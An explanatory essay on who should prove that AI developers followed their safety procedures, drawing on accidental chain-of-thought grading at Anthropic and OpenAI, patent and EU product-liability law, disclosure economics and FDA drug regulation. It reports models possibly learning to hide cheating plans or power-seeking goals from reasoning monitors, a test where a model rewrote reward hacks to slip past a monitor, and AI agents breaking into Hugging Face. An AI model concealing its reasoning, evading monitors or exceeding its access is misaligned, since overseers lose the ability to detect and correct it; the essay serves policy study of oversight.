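# Requiring AI developers to prove, before release, that they followed their safety procedures

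## What has to be proved, by whom, and what happens if it is not

Companies that build advanced AI models usually publish a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, with each release. Besides describing the model's behaviour, such as how often it refuses harmful requests, the card describes what the company did, which outsiders can rarely check. A developer might state, for example, that during training no automated grader saw the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Graders are programs, often AI models themselves, that score a model's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If a grader penalises reasoning that mentions a plan to cheat, the model may learn to stop mentioning such plans while still acting on them. Safety staff who later read the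 reasoning for signs of trouble would then have less evidence.

Nobody can tell from a finished model's answers which text the graders read, and the developer holds the training code and logs. A lawmaker who cares about a claim regarding what the graders read therefore has to decide whether the developer must prove it before release, or whether anyone who doubts it must show that it is false.

Developers have been wrong about whether they train against chains of thought. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it does not, with two exceptions. One was a technical error that let the scoring code see the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes (single attempts at a task). The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate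 processes*, an article from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, criticised the company for this and applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. Redwood's later article, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, reports that OpenAI built a detection system, ran it over its own earlier training runs, and found that graders had read chains of thought there too. Specialists who follow the question closely had believed otherwise and had no means of checking.

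### Burdens, standards and defaults

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a fact, and the party that has it loses if the fact stays unproven. In most civil disputes it falls on the person who brings the claim, and in a criminal trial on the prosecution. Lawyers divide it into the burden of production, which is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the decision-maker. Different parties can have these two burdens on the same issue. For example, a defendant who pleads self-defence to a murder charge must typically point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then convince the jury that she did not act in self-defence.

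A legislature could split the burden of proof on the grader claim in the same way. It could require the developer to hand over its training logs but leave a regulator to convince a judge that graders saw the reasoning. The developer would then lose if it handed over nothing, but win if its logs were ambiguous. If the developer also bore the burden of persuasion, it would lose when the logs were ambiguous. Only the developer can produce the logs, and it has little reason to keep clear ones if ambiguity helps it win.

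The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Civil courts usually require that a fact be more likely true than not. For some matters, American courts use a stricter standard, "clear and convincing evidence". Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which has no official numerical threshold. Lawmakers can also use a presumption, a rule that treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it. For example, they might presume that graders saw the chain of thought in any training run whose logs have disappeared.

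The default outcome determines whether a model is released when nobody proves anything either way. Suppose that the release of Mythos Preview depended on whether the exposure in 8% of episodes made the model's reasoning text less trustworthy. Anthropic reported that it was uncertain how far the error had affected the model's reasoning, and thought it plausible that there was some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. On this evidence, Anthropic could not prove that the error did no damage, and a regulator could not prove that it did. A rule that bars release until the developer proves there was no damage would therefore block the model, while a rule that permits release unless a regulator proves damage would allow it.

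The burden of proof matters in this example only because the evidence doesn't settle what effect the exposure had. Anthropic disclosed that graders saw some chains of thought, so a rule that allowed no exposure would block the release no matter who had the burden of proof.

Let *p* be the probability, in the decision-maker's view, that the error did no damage, and let *s* be the standard of proof. If the developer must prove there was no damage, the release goes ahead only when *p* is greater than *s*. If the regulator must prove damage, it can block the release only when 1 − *p* is greater than *s*, so the release goes ahead whenever *p* is at least 1 − *s*. The two rules give different results when *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. That range runs from 0.1 to 0.9 when the standard is 0.9, but shrinks to the single point 0.5 when the standard is "more likely than not". Moving the burden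 of persuasion therefore changes few outcomes under the ordinary civil standard and many under a demanding one, provided the decision-maker can estimate *p*. A regulator with no evidence has no basis for an estimate, so the outcome then depends on the burden of production and the default.

In the case Redwood Research reviewed, OpenAI gave two pieces of evidence that its grading error had done little harm. Access to the models' reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, but estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had taught the models to leave concerning things, such as power-seeking goals, out of their reasoning. The measurements could have missed this. If a model mentioned such goals in one affected episode in a thousand,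 and the grader marked down only those episodes, the model could learn not to mention them while the general measure stayed flat. A 3% estimate would easily meet a requirement to show that, more likely than not, nothing of the kind happened, but not a requirement to bring the chance below 1%.

The reviewer also found OpenAI's post "very reasonable" if he assumed the best about what it left out, but "absolutely not convincing" if he assumed that its authors had selected what to report in order to persuade. Whoever chooses between those assumptions decides who bears the burden of persuasion, whether or not a statute assigns it.

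Developers already set their own defaults for what happens when evidence of safety is lacking. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. Such a framework is a published document stating which risks a developer tests for and which safeguards each result triggers. OpenAI's default was to keep the run on hold without further evidence, but it chose that default, judged the evidence itself, and could change either the default or its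 judgment.

Proposals for common rules also differ on who bears the burden of proof. By November 2026, OpenAI was arguing that all developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under a draft bill from Anthropic, release would be the default, and the government would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

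### Safety and process compliance

A law can require a developer to prove that its model is safe, or to prove process compliance, which means having carried out the required safety procedures. Proving safety partly involves predicting how the model will behave with a great many users in situations that nobody has tried, and any set of tests covers only a small sample of those situations. Process compliance concerns past events, such as whether somebody ran a test before the release, and good records can establish whether they happened.

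That makes process compliance easier to prove, though it is still hard to prove that something never happened. Redwood Research estimated that an audit of 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% error, provided the auditor knew what to look for. The chance that 100 random samples all miss a fault present in 8% of episodes is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about one in 4,000. A separate, earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and an audit of 100 would find a fault that rare less than 1% of the time. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that the exposure rate is below 0.01% needs about 30,000 random samples with no exposure in any of them. Redwood also proposed an automated check, in which engineers alter only the chain of thought in a stored episode and see whether the score changes. A rule that requires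 proof of "no exposure" has to specify how much sampling and testing is enough.

Even complete proof that a developer followed its safety procedure does not show that the procedure was adequate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed, during limited internal use, in novel ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations. Records could have accurately shown that staff ran every one of the old evaluations on time without giving any sign of these failures.

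Anthropic reports that before training Mythos Preview, it checked the training environments (the tasks and scoring rules on which the model practises) for flaws that would reward bad behaviour. Staff fixed the numerous problems they found, but the check missed others, and Anthropic has not quantified how effective it is. Anthropic could use logs of the check to prove little more than that it took place.

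Anthropic also tested how well its monitoring of training works. Staff gave the monitor realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task, and the monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to trigger a severe rating. They then let Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught. The model had up to ten rounds and could see the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers these conditions unrealistically hostile, because it does not train its models against the monitor. Results like these give a regulator some idea of how much proof of compliance is worth, which it could not get from knowing only that monitoring was switched on.

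A developer can also skip a step without making its model dangerous. Redwood Research thought OpenAI's accidental grading was unlikely to have done important damage, and did not believe current models were capable enough for their misalignment to cause a catastrophe directly. A law that blocked release for every breach of procedure would hold back some models that would have done no harm.

The case for still requiring proof of process rests on how developers argue for safety. Suppose a developer calls a model safe partly because staff read its reasoning in tests and found no sign of deceit. That argument assumes training did not teach the model to keep signs of deceit out of its reasoning. If the assumption is false, the test results are much weaker evidence of safety. Redwood Research made the general point about Anthropic that if a company cannot be confident its development is going to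 plan, others cannot trust its safety assessments. It added that Anthropic's risk argument did not rely heavily on the chain of thought, which limits how much this breach weakened the argument.

### The records, and how they fail

A developer that has to prove process compliance will rely mostly on its own records. Five kinds matter most:

- Test plans state in advance what the developer will test, on which version of the model, and which results would stop the release.
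- Training logs hold what the computers did, including which code ran and what text each grader received. They are the main evidence for the claim about graders.
- Evaluation results consist of scores and, ideally, the full transcripts behind them, so that someone else can score the transcripts again.
- Sign-offs show who approved a step, when, and on what evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to advance from research to use by employees, and from there to outside customers.
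- Incident reports set out what went wrong, when staff noticed and what they did about it. Anthropic's paragraph on the 8% error is a short one.

Any of these may be missing because nobody made the record, somebody deleted it, or the developer has it and will not show it. An outsider cannot examine the record in any of these cases. Anthropic's risk report includes notes that the company has redacted content to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI withheld the amount of RL training as commercially sensitive, and Redwood Research identified it as the most important fact missing from the company's account. OpenAI filled some other gaps when the reviewers asked, adding answers to their most important questions. The remaining gaps would have counted against OpenAI if it had carried a legal burden of persuasion, but they protect the company where the doubters carry that burden.

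A record may also be contemporaneous, meaning made when the recorded act took place, or after-the-fact, meaning written later, either as an honest reconstruction or with a false date. An honest reconstruction can be useful. OpenAI's scan of old training runs was one, and a second team with access to the same data could repeat it, which isn't possible with an employee's memory of a meeting.

Writing a procedure late does the most harm when it is a test plan, because an author who already knows the results can choose the tests that the model passed. Nobody can judge compliance unless the procedure was written beforehand. In an earlier episode, Claude Opus 4's reasoning reached the scoring process. Redwood Research's account suggests this happened because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether avoiding it was a priority. Without a settled rule at the time, nobody can determine afterwards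 whether staff complied.

Finally, somebody may invent a record, such as a sign-off for a review that nobody held or scores for a test that nobody ran. OpenAI has stated that it introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra before broader internal deployment. Nothing suggests that this is false, but a reader outside the company cannot tell whether the evaluation could have stopped the model or was just a form that an employee filled in. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for the transcripts of AI agents. Such storage prevents later edits but cannot show that the first entry was true.

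An entry can be false without anyone being dishonest. Before Anthropic discovered its error, an engineer could have certified in good faith and on the correct date that graders had no access to the reasoning of Opus 4.6. An inspector looking for missing, late or invented records would have accepted this false certificate.

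## Why courts put the burden on the party that controls the process

In civil cases, the claimant usually bears the burden of proof. This works badly when the defendant controls the evidence that would settle the dispute, because a claimant with a good case can lose for lack of evidence. Patent law and product liability law both address this by shifting part of the burden to the party that controls the process.

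### Process patents

A patent can protect a way of making something rather than the thing itself. Suppose a company patents a process for making a drug compound, and a rival then sells the same compound. The patent owner can buy and analyse the rival's tablets, but different processes can produce identical tablets, and the owner cannot enter the rival's factory to see which process it uses.

Germany moved the burden of proof in such cases in 1891, and Italy, Belgium and Spain also adopted the rule. It is now part of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the legal website IPPT, in *Article 34*, reproduces the wording. Courts must have the authority to order a defendant to prove that it makes an identical product by a different process. Each member country must also presume, in at least one of the following situations, that an identical product made without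 the owner's consent came from the patented process:

- The product that the patented process yields is new.
- There is a substantial likelihood that the rival used the patented process, and the owner has made reasonable efforts to find out which process the rival used but has failed.

In both situations, the court has some reason to suspect infringement before the defendant has to prove anything. If the product is new, there may be only one known way to make it. If it is not new, the patent owner has to show why infringement is likely and what it did to investigate. In both cases, the owner must also show that the products are identical. The defendant bears the burden of persuasion only on how its own factory works, which it knows and the owner does not.

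Proving this could force a defendant to reveal its methods to a competitor. Article 34 therefore requires courts to take account of the defendant's legitimate interest in protecting its manufacturing and business secrets, but lets each country decide how.

A claim that no grader saw a model's chain of thought resembles a claim about a factory process, because it can't be checked from the finished product and the producer has the evidence. But an expert can usually visit a factory and watch the process, whereas a training run is over by the time anyone asks about it. Repeating the run may be very expensive, so the court has to rely on records. Article 34 also applies only once there is a lawsuit and some ground for suspicion. It is a better precedent for making developers answer a well-supported doubt than for making them prove compliance before every release.

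### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Product Liability Directive* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. Under Article 10, the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, the European Union acknowledges that claimants often know far less than manufacturers about how a product works and how it was made.

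Suppose an AI assistant deletes a user's personal files, and she pays a specialist to recover them and then sues the developer. Under Article 9 of the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. According to the directive's recitals, this includes new documents that the developer has to create by compiling or classifying existing evidence. The court can require the developer to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand, and can restrict access to documents and hearings to protect trade secrets.

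If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. The European Union describes this presumption as an incentive to comply with the duty to disclose. The developer can still rebut the presumption, but the user no longer loses just because the developer kept the evidence.

Article 10 also requires the court to presume a defect if she shows that the assistant broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If she has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

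If a case remains so technical, even after disclosure, that the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, she needs to show only that it is likely. The European Union gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She has to argue that the difficulties exist, but does not have to prove it. The European Union also notes that national courts often demand a high degree of probability.

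This lowers the standard of proof without moving the whole burden. The recitals state that the aim is to help claimants while "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". The presumption that applies when a developer withholds evidence also does little against false evidence. A developer that hands over a forged test report appears to have obeyed the disclosure order, so the user has to discover the forgery before she can benefit from the presumption.

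Software is a product under the directive, even when it runs in the cloud, and the European Union treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Manufacturers can ordinarily escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if it came from software or updates within their control. They can also use a "development risk" defence by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may restrict or remove that defence.

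Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used purely for work, and loss of data not used for work. The directive also applies only to products placed on the market or put into service. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Hugging Face could not use the directive to claim for damage to its business.

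Liability depends on the state of the product rather than on whether the developer followed its safety procedures, so a developer that skipped all of them can win if its model was sound and the law did not require them.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

The directive requires each member state to pass a national law by 9 December 2026. The original text applied the old rules to products marketed before that date and the new rules to products marketed "after 9 December", so neither set covered products marketed on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the wording to "after 8 December".

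About two months before the deadline, Hungary and Croatia had finished writing the directive into national law, 12 countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Finland and Sweden had dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficulties of proof, which makes the presumption easier to obtain there. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, Ireland's government had said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft. Claimants generally cannot invoke a directive against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline they must rely on existing national law until a new act takes effect.

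Germany's new product liability act, published on 27 October, goes further than the directive. Courts can also order third parties such as suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). This could matter when a claimant sues the maker of an app that runs on another company's AI model. But if the model's developer is not a defendant, its refusal to disclose does not create a presumption that the app is defective, although the court can consider penalties.

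The German act also protects secrets through the "Düsseldorf procedure", which it borrows from patent disputes. The court appoints an expert to examine sensitive material, such as source code or training data, and assess whether it needs to stay confidential. During this stage, the other side's lawyers can see the evidence, but their client cannot. The court then decides how much of the expert's opinion may enter the main case. Where such a procedure exists, a developer has less excuse for refusing to show its training logs because they contain trade secrets.

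In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt more directly with a developer's conduct. It covered claims that someone was at fault for harm involving AI. Courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The formal notice of withdrawal is dated 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

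Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal again in October 2026. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law, and that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the incidents behind the debate include harm that AI agents caused before any commercial release. The Product Liability Directive is poorly suited to such cases.

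Italy has passed some rules of this kind on its own. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, covers damages claims for harm from the use of an AI system. The court can order the defendant to produce system logs, risk-management documents and information on human oversight. If the defendant withholds documents required by the EU AI Act without justification, the court may treat the claimant's alleged facts as admitted. When a claim is based on a breach of the Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage, but the defendant can rebut this. Proof that the system conformed to the Act does not by itself exclude liability.

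Britain has only a proposal so far. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### When complying is cheaper than forging

None of these laws shows whether moving the burden makes companies more careful. A simple cost comparison shows when it might.

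Suppose following the required safety procedure costs a developer *c*. If outsiders must prove a breach, a developer that skips the procedure pays a fine *F* only if they succeed, which happens with probability *p*. Its expected fine is *pF*, so a developer that considers only money complies when *c* < *pF*.

Now suppose that the developer must prove compliance before it can release the model. Following the procedure costs *c*, and keeping adequate records costs *k*. If the developer skips the procedure and forges the records, it pays *f* for the forgery and, with probability *q*, is caught and pays a penalty *G*. The developer complies when *c* + *k* < *f* + *qG* and the release is worth more than *c* + *k*. If the release is worth less than either option would cost, the developer gives it up.

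Suppose, for illustration, that the procedure costs 10, record-keeping costs 1, forgery costs 1, and both penalties are 50. If outsiders have a 5% chance of proving a breach, the expected fine is 2.5. The developer saves 10 by skipping the procedure, so it does not comply.

Once the developer bears the burden of proof, honest compliance costs it 11. With a 10% chance of detection, forgery has an expected cost of 1 + 0.10 × 50 = 6, so the developer still skips the procedure and now forges its records as well. With a 30% chance, the expected cost of forgery rises to 16, so the developer complies.

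Complying costs the developer less than forging records once the chance of detecting forgery exceeds (*c* + *k* − *f*)/*G*, which is 20% here. Before the burden moved, the developer would have complied if outsiders had more than a 20% chance of proving a breach. The two thresholds are equal because the example uses the same penalty for both offences and the same cost for keeping records as for forging them. So here, moving the burden doesn't reduce how often the authorities need to catch offenders.

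Moving the burden changes what outsiders have to look for. When they must prove a breach, they have to search for evidence inside a company that may have no duty to keep any. When the developer must prove compliance, an inspector who suspects forgery already has a document to compare with computer logs and earlier versions, and can interview the people who signed it. Moving the burden therefore helps if *q* is easier to raise than *p*, for example because the developer had to lodge a fingerprint of each record with an outside party when the record was made.

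A legislature could also raise the penalty. If the chance of detection stays at 10%, the penalty for forgery has to exceed 100 before compliance is cheaper. Very large penalties deter a company less when it cannot pay them or does not expect courts to impose them.

Weak detection also puts honest developers at a disadvantage. Suppose a release is worth 8 but costs 11 to make honestly. An honest developer would not release, but a forger who faces a 10% chance of detection would, because the forger's expected cost is 6. If the chance of detection is 30%, neither would release.

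The calculation treats a company as one person with perfect knowledge of its own conduct. Forgery in a real company may need the cooperation of several employees, any of whom could report it, which raises *q*. Anthropic's grading error, however, was unintentional. A penalty can't deter an unintentional error, though it can give a company reason to spend more on checking.

### Reading silence as bad news

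A legal duty to prove compliance might seem unnecessary if people drew the right conclusion when a developer provided no proof. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions sellers reveal what they know without being legally required to.

Imagine five developers whose safety work deserves marks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own mark and can prove it for free. If customers assume that a silent developer has the average mark of 3, the developers with 4 and 5 gain by proving theirs. Customers then assume that a silent developer has the average of the remaining marks, which is 2, so the developer with 3 proves its mark too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the developer with 2 does the same. Only the developer with 1 stays silent,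 and customers can infer its mark from its silence.

This stops working if proof is expensive. Suppose that proving a mark costs a developer the equivalent of 0.6 of a mark. The developer with 2 would net 1.4 by proving its mark but gets 1.5 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and customers cannot distinguish it from the developer with 1. The higher the cost, the more developers can stay silent without revealing that they are the worst.

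Easy forgery does more damage. If a developer whose safety work rates a 1 can produce convincing evidence of a 5, customers can no longer trust evidence of a 5 from anyone. Developers with good safety work then gain less from documenting it. Ronald Dye described a different problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If customers think a company may not have the information, they cannot treat its silence as an admission.

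The reasoning also depends on people being suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A second player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first player earned more for a high guess.

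Disclosure was free and nobody could lie, so by the argument above only players with a 1 should have stayed silent. But players usually revealed high numbers and often withheld lower ones. When they heard nothing, many guessers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high. On average, the players who stayed silent had correctly predicted how the guessers would react. Guessers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round.

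The public rarely gets that kind of feedback about AI developers. A person who trusts a system card may never learn which tests the company left out.

*Complex Disclosure* (2022), a later experiment by the same researchers, required players to reveal the number truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. They could give the number directly or split it into as many as 20 smaller numbers for the reader to add. Players chose complicated reports more than half the time, and profited because readers made systematic mistakes. A developer could similarly meet a duty to disclose its training logs by handing over millions of lines that nobody has time to check.

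Judges and regulators have more time than laboratory players with small sums at stake, and they can ask for help. The experiments still suggest that a rule requiring suspicion works better than relying on each reader to remember to be suspicious. When a court must presume a defect because the defendant withheld evidence, it draws the conclusion that many of the guessers failed to draw. The Product Liability Directive also addresses excessive complexity by letting courts demand evidence in an easily understandable form.

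### Assigning the burden to the better-informed party

A party's greater knowledge is a reason to give it the burden of proof, but its cost of producing evidence also matters. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997), by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, proposes assigning the burden in whichever way resolves disputes at the lowest total cost. In the paper's basic model, the evidence is truthful and both sides can present it, though their costs may differ. A claimant with the burden presents the evidence only when the defendant broke the rule, and a defendant with the burden presents it only when it followed the rule.

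Suppose 5% of developers skip a required test. If outsiders have the burden of proof and must spend 50 to prove each breach, the average cost is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 per developer. If developers have the burden and each compliant developer spends 1 to prove compliance, the average cost is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Developers should therefore have the burden, even though nearly all of them obey the rule. If outsiders could prove a breach for 10, their average cost would fall to 0.5, and they should have the burden instead.

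Outsiders effectively cannot obtain training logs that exist only inside the company, so the burden of proving what those logs show belongs with the developer. Outsiders can sometimes test whether a finished model refuses certain requests, so there is less reason to shift the burden for that claim. Who should bear the burden can therefore depend on the safety procedure. Hay and Spier's comparison also relies on truthful evidence. If false records are easy to produce and hard to detect, the 0.95 provides little information.

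In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Louis Kaplow argued that the strength of evidence required should depend on how the rule affects behaviour, not just on whether a fact is more likely true than false. A rule that is demanding for defendants deters harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless or useful acts by people who fear they could not prove their innocence. The best standard can be far stricter or far more lenient than "more likely than not".

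Under Kaplow's approach, a developer should face a heavier burden when skipping a test could lead to severe harm and delaying the release would do the public little harm. A developer would need less proof to release a small update to a translation tool than to release a model that can attack computer networks. A burden that stops many useful releases to prevent a few minor harms would be a mistake even if the developer held all the evidence.

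### Lost records and unwritten ones

A rule intended to prevent forgery can lead a developer that obeyed the law to forge records. Suppose a developer ran a required test but a storage failure destroyed the results. If the law requires those results before release, it treats this developer like one that never ran the test. If the release is worth 100 to the developer, it is also strongly tempted to write replacement results and backdate them. In the example with a 30% chance of detection, forgery has an expected cost of 16, far less than the loss of the release.

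Excusing every loss would be no better, because a developer that had skipped the test could claim to have lost its records. The law can instead let the developer repeat the test. At a cost of 10, repeating it is cheaper than forgery, and the new result is useful even if the developer lied about having run the test before. Some things cannot be reproduced, such as what a grader saw during a particular training run. For these, a rebuttable presumption is fairer than an automatic refusal, because the developer can use backups, old versions of the code or other surviving evidence to show what happened.

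The Product Liability Directive requires defendants to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer whose logs burned in a fire has not withheld them. The same wording protects a developer that never kept records, unless another law required them. The European Union partly closes this gap by extending the presumption of defect to products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. This extension covers records of how a product behaves in use, but not every record of how its maker trained and tested it.

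Companies may also put less in writing because they fear lawsuits. An engineer who suspects that a grader can see the chain of thought might message a colleague about it. If a court could later order the company to disclose that message, its lawyers may prefer a phone call. The company then has fewer damaging records but also less information about its own problems. Confidentiality rules do not remove the fear, because they keep the message from competitors and the public but still let the judge use it against the company.

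In his August 2024 judgment in the American government's search monopoly case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had trained employees to avoid certain terms in writing, and its chat system deleted internal messages after 24 hours by default. The case concerned competition law rather than safety, but an AI developer would have similar reasons to avoid candid messages about risk.

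Moving the burden of proof changes these incentives for some records. When outsiders must prove a breach, every frank note increases their chance of success. In the example, a note that raises *p* from 5% to 10% costs the developer another 2.5 in expected fines. If the developer must instead prove that it ran a test, a missing test record can block the release. Lawyers have begun to give advice consistent with this. Matheson tells life science companies to preserve evidence about product safety, performance and decision-making and keep it easy to retrieve, though this doesn't show that companies do so.

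Fear of lawsuits can still discourage developers from recording anything they do not have to prove. A law can require test plans, results and sign-offs, but it can't list every doubt that an employee ought to write down. A developer could keep all the required records while its staff discuss their worries only in person. Legislators could reduce the fear by preventing claimants from using voluntary reports of safety problems as proof of fault, while still letting regulators read them. But injured people would then lose some of the best evidence of what the developer knew.

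## Drug regulation: proof before sale, and what followed when records were forged

Since 1938, manufacturers in the United States have had to prove that a new drug is safe before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the proof, which consists mostly of the manufacturers' own records. In the late 1980s, and again after 2005, the FDA found that companies had falsified those records on a large scale.

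### From safety to effectiveness

In 1937 an American company, Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. The liquid contained a poison also found in antifreeze and killed 107 people, most of them children, according to the FDA. No law required Massengill to test it for safety before selling it. The company broke the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing ethanol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

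Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. A manufacturer now had to apply to FDA and show that its drug was safe. But approval was automatic if FDA did not act within a set period, according to FDA's *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*. An application with weak evidence could therefore succeed if nobody at the agency rejected it in time.

This default mattered when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at FDA, kept it off the American market by repeatedly telling the applicant that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the review period. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. It also required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, according to FDA's *Time Line*. The law calls for "substantial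 evidence" of effectiveness, which means adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts.

An application for a new drug now includes animal studies, human trials with data on individual patients, a description of how the company makes and tests the drug, and a proposed label stating the drug's uses and doses. FDA can check the trial results against patients' records and inspect the factory before deciding whether to approve the drug.

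### When a sound drug is still illegal

A separate rule covers how manufacturers make drugs, and it is the part of drug law closest to requiring proper process. Under the U.S. Code's *Adulterated drugs and devices*, a drug counts as adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to "current good manufacturing practice". Selling an adulterated drug is illegal, and the government does not have to show that anything is wrong with the drug itself.

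Tests of the finished product can miss many defects. Suppose a factory makes a million tablets, and one in 10,000 contains residue from the previous product. Testing destroys a tablet, so the laboratory can test only a few, and a sample of 100 would miss the residue about 99% of the time. The manufacturer learns more by checking that workers cleaned the machine between products.

FDA's regulations therefore require a second person to verify the cleaning. The manufacturer must also keep a complete record of each batch, and its quality staff must review that record before the batch goes on sale.

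If FDA takes a manufacturer to court, the government still has to prove the breach. But the regulations require the records, so a missing or false record is itself a breach, and a manufacturer gains nothing by not keeping records. The European Union's Product Liability Directive is weaker here because it mostly makes defendants disclose only the evidence they have. An AI rule equivalent to FDA's would make it illegal to release a model without the required logs of what the graders saw, however well the model behaved.

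### The generic drug scandal

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug. Since 1984, a company has been able to win approval for a generic without repeating the original trials of safety and effectiveness. It mainly has to show bioequivalence, meaning that its version delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood, at about the same rate, as the original. The FDA also examines records of trial production runs, called pilot batches. Approval therefore depended on a few samples and documents. The first generic on the market could expect to earn the most.

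Vitarine Pharmaceuticals wanted to sell a copy of Dyazide, a blood pressure drug. It put brand-name Dyazide into its own capsules and submitted them for testing, as its chief executive admitted in the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug*. The tests therefore compared Dyazide with itself, and their conclusion would have been false even if the independent laboratory had carried out every test properly and recorded every result honestly. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet's *Debarment proceedings*, Vitarine's supposed copies of six brand-name drugs were the originals. A court sentenced Vitarine's head of research and development to 27 months in jail.

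Two employees at Bolar, which also sold a generic Dyazide, filled in sections of an unfinished production record for one batch and backdated it to when the company made the batch, according to an FDA notice that Pink Sheet described. FDA then had difficulty determining whether the bioequivalence tests had used that batch. Staff at the testing laboratory had noticed that Bolar's test sample was a darker yellow than its other samples, according to Pink Sheet's *SmithKline Attacks Generic Substitution for Dyazide*. Prosecutors also accused a Bolar manager of rewriting a research notebook before giving it to FDA investigators, according to Pink Sheet's *Former Generic Industry Exec Who Went Undercover For DOJ No Longer Debarred*.

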